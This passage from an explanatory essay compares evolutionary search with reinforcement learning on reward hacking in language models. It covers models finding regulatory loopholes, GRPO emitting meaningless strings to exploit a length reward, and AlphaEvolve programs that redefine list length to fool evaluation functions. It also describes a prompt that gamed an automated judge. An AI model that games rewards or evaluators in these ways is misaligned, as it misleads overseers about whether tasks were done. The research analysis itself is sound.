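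Surprisingly, the unchanged model found as many historical loopholes as the evolutionary search and slightly more in the invented worlds. Many of these exploits were therefore already among the plans it was likely to write.

The evolutionary search also produced less realistic plans. On a four-point feasibility scale, a language model rated the evolved historical plans at 1.9 on average and those from reinforcement learning at 2.8. It also judged that the evolved plans would do more harm if they worked, which Liu and colleagues attribute to invented details about the institutions. An Atari search doesn't have this problem, because the emulator carries out every move.

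Liu and colleagues also extended reinforcement learning from 10 rounds to 100 in five historical settings. It kept finding new loopholes, between 12 and 65 per setting by the end. In most settings, however, the highest score came early, in one case in the first round, so the extra rounds often found more loopholes without raising the best score. The added rules probably contributed to the variety of loopholes. Liu and colleagues did not do a matching long run of the evolutionary search.

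### Training a model to give short answers

The evolutionary search in that study changed text instead of a network's parameters. Qiu and colleagues made a comparison closer to the Atari algorithms. They trained a model with seven billion parameters to answer briefly, using their evolution strategy and GRPO separately. The only two training questions were what 3 + 5 is and whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds.

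The reward compared the length of the model's answer $y$ with that of the shortest correct answer $s$:

$$R = -\left|\,\text{len}(y) - \text{len}(s)\,\right|.$$

This objective has an obvious flaw, since it ignores what the answer says. For the sum, any single character earns as much as "8".

Each method generated 30 responses per question in each of 1,000 rounds, with four training runs per setting. Some GRPO runs had a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities differ from those of the original model. With no penalty or a very weak one, GRPO sometimes learned to print short strings of meaningless symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this. Qiu and colleagues saw no such behaviour with the evolution strategy, which had no penalty.

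| Method | KL penalty | Average reward (rescaled) | KL divergence from the original | Meaningless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | none reported |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | none reported |
| Evolution strategy, less noise | none | 0.889 | 0.274 | none reported |
| Evolution strategy, more noise | none | 0.919 | 0.813 | none reported |

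The averages in the first two rows leave out the models that exploited the reward, and Qiu and colleagues do not say how many there were. Even if the evolution strategy produced no exploits in the eight runs behind the last two rows, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 37%. The zero is also in some doubt, because *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about the paper, says the evolution strategy produced a couple of exploiting answers, though far fewer than reinforcement learning.

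Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO chooses each token, a short piece of text, with some randomness, so it has many chances to produce a meaningless symbol that earns a reward. In their evolution strategy, each altered model always picks its most probable token, as the Freiburg policies always took their top-rated action. The second is that evolution strategies favour networks that still score well after small changes, and that such changes usually ruin the score of a network that relies on an exploit.

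Commenters on the forum post doubted the second explanation. One saw no reason an exploit should be more fragile than an intended solution, and suggested measuring how adding noise to an exploiting model changes its reward. Another pointed out that with very little noise, an evolution strategy estimates the same gradient as reinforcement learning, so the two should behave alike.

### Distance from the original model

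The evolution strategy may also have avoided the exploit because it changed the model less. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization can push a model beyond the range where its reward is reliable. A method that stays closer to the original model would then exploit the reward less, whatever kind of search it used.

The outputs in Qiu and colleagues' experiment fit this objection. Both versions of the evolution strategy had a lower KL divergence than any GRPO setting in the table and earned similar rewards. But the GRPO setting with the highest divergence, 1.591, produced no meaningless answers. The table omits the models that exploited the reward, so we can't tell from it whether their divergence was even higher.

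In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a model with four billion parameters on several tasks and measured how far its parameters moved. After the first task, the evolution strategy had moved them 87 times as far as GRPO had, with similar accuracy.

Most of that movement was a random walk. In each round, a parameter that has no effect on the score still moves by a random amount with variance $\alpha^2/N$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $N$ the number of variants. Over $T$ rounds and $d$ such parameters, the squared distance grows to about

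$$\frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.00075$, four billion parameters, 100 rounds and 30 variants, the formula predicts a distance of about 87, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3. After 400 rounds over four tasks, the predicted and measured distances are both 173. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found that a small subset of the larger changes accounted for the gains and that most of the others contributed little.

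Distance in parameters is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Changes in output are more informative, but they depend on which questions the model is asked. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, training on an arithmetic task changed the model's answers to that task less under the evolution strategy than under GRPO, with a divergence of 0.21 against 0.38. But when the model was trained on mathematics, its chemistry answers shifted by 0.62 under the evolution strategy and only 0.01 under GRPO. These figures varied widely between runs. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also found that divergence kept growing under an evolution strategy but not under GRPO, although its version of GRPO included a KL penalty.

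The objection could therefore still apply to the short-answer experiment, but evolution strategies do not always stay closer to the original model. Even if they did, they would not necessarily be less likely to exploit a flawed reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that how far a method can move is not enough to rank its vulnerability, because a long move may end where the reward is accurate and a short one may land on a nearby exploit.

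In one experiment, a KL penalty prevented strings of meaningless symbols, which are far from a language model's normal output. Plans for using regulatory loopholes are close to normal output, since the unchanged model already wrote many of them. When Liu and colleagues added KL penalties of five strengths in three historical settings, the model found between 67% and 73% of the loopholes, compared with 70% without a penalty.

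The Atari policies began as random networks, so they had no sensible behaviour to stay close to. A policy that stayed closer to its starting point would usually not have learned to play.

### AlphaEvolve and the redefined length

Evolutionary search can also produce ingenious exploits when a language model proposes the changes. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for programs that solve a problem. It uses language models to alter existing programs, scores the results with an evaluation function written for the experiment, and builds on promising ones. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments.

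AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but that function has to work with whatever a candidate program returns. One user reported that the system had created its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length". An evaluation function that relies on the length of such a list gets whatever number the new definition returns. In earlier trials, some programs had scored highly by returning a data type the evaluation function did not expect.

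The developers added a critique step, in which a language model checks each experiment for known weaknesses before the search begins. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective against common exploits, but others still appeared often during the searches. The check runs before the search has produced any programs, so it is better suited to familiar loopholes than to new ones.

Users caught many of the remaining exploits by studying score charts and pictures of the mathematical objects that the programs had built. They then closed the loophole and started again. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The study does not report how many of the 2,300 experiments contained an exploit, and it did not include reinforcement learning, so it cannot show which method produces more exploits.

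Wahi describes a much simpler case, in which a change to a prompt raised the pass rate of a system's explanations with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

### Random noise and informed changes

These exploits depend on knowledge that the Atari searches lacked. Language models are trained on a great deal of code and many descriptions of rules and ways around them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models exploit badly specified objectives without any training on the task. A model can use its knowledge of programming to redefine the length of a list in a single step.

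The noise in canonical ES contains no information about Q\*bert, so a change that leads towards the blinking pyramid is no more likely than an equally large change in any other direction. This is one reason why 60 plans can uncover many regulatory loopholes, while a Freiburg training run could test more than a million variants without finding the bug. The rates from Liu and colleagues and the stories about AlphaEvolve are therefore no basis for estimating how often random search exploits a game.

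Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy is more relevant, because its noise is just as uninformed. But it starts from a trained model, so even a randomly altered copy usually still writes sensible text. Its exploit was also much easier, since any short string would do, while the Q\*bert exploit required a precise sequence of moves.

Given those limits, the comparisons are weak evidence against the idea that evolutionary search is especially prone to exploiting flaws. It exploited them less than unpenalized reinforcement learning did in the short-answer experiment, and about equally often in the simulated regulations. Neither experiment varied the evolutionary search's budget, so they provide no evidence on whether using hundreds of processors made the Q\*bert bug easier to find.
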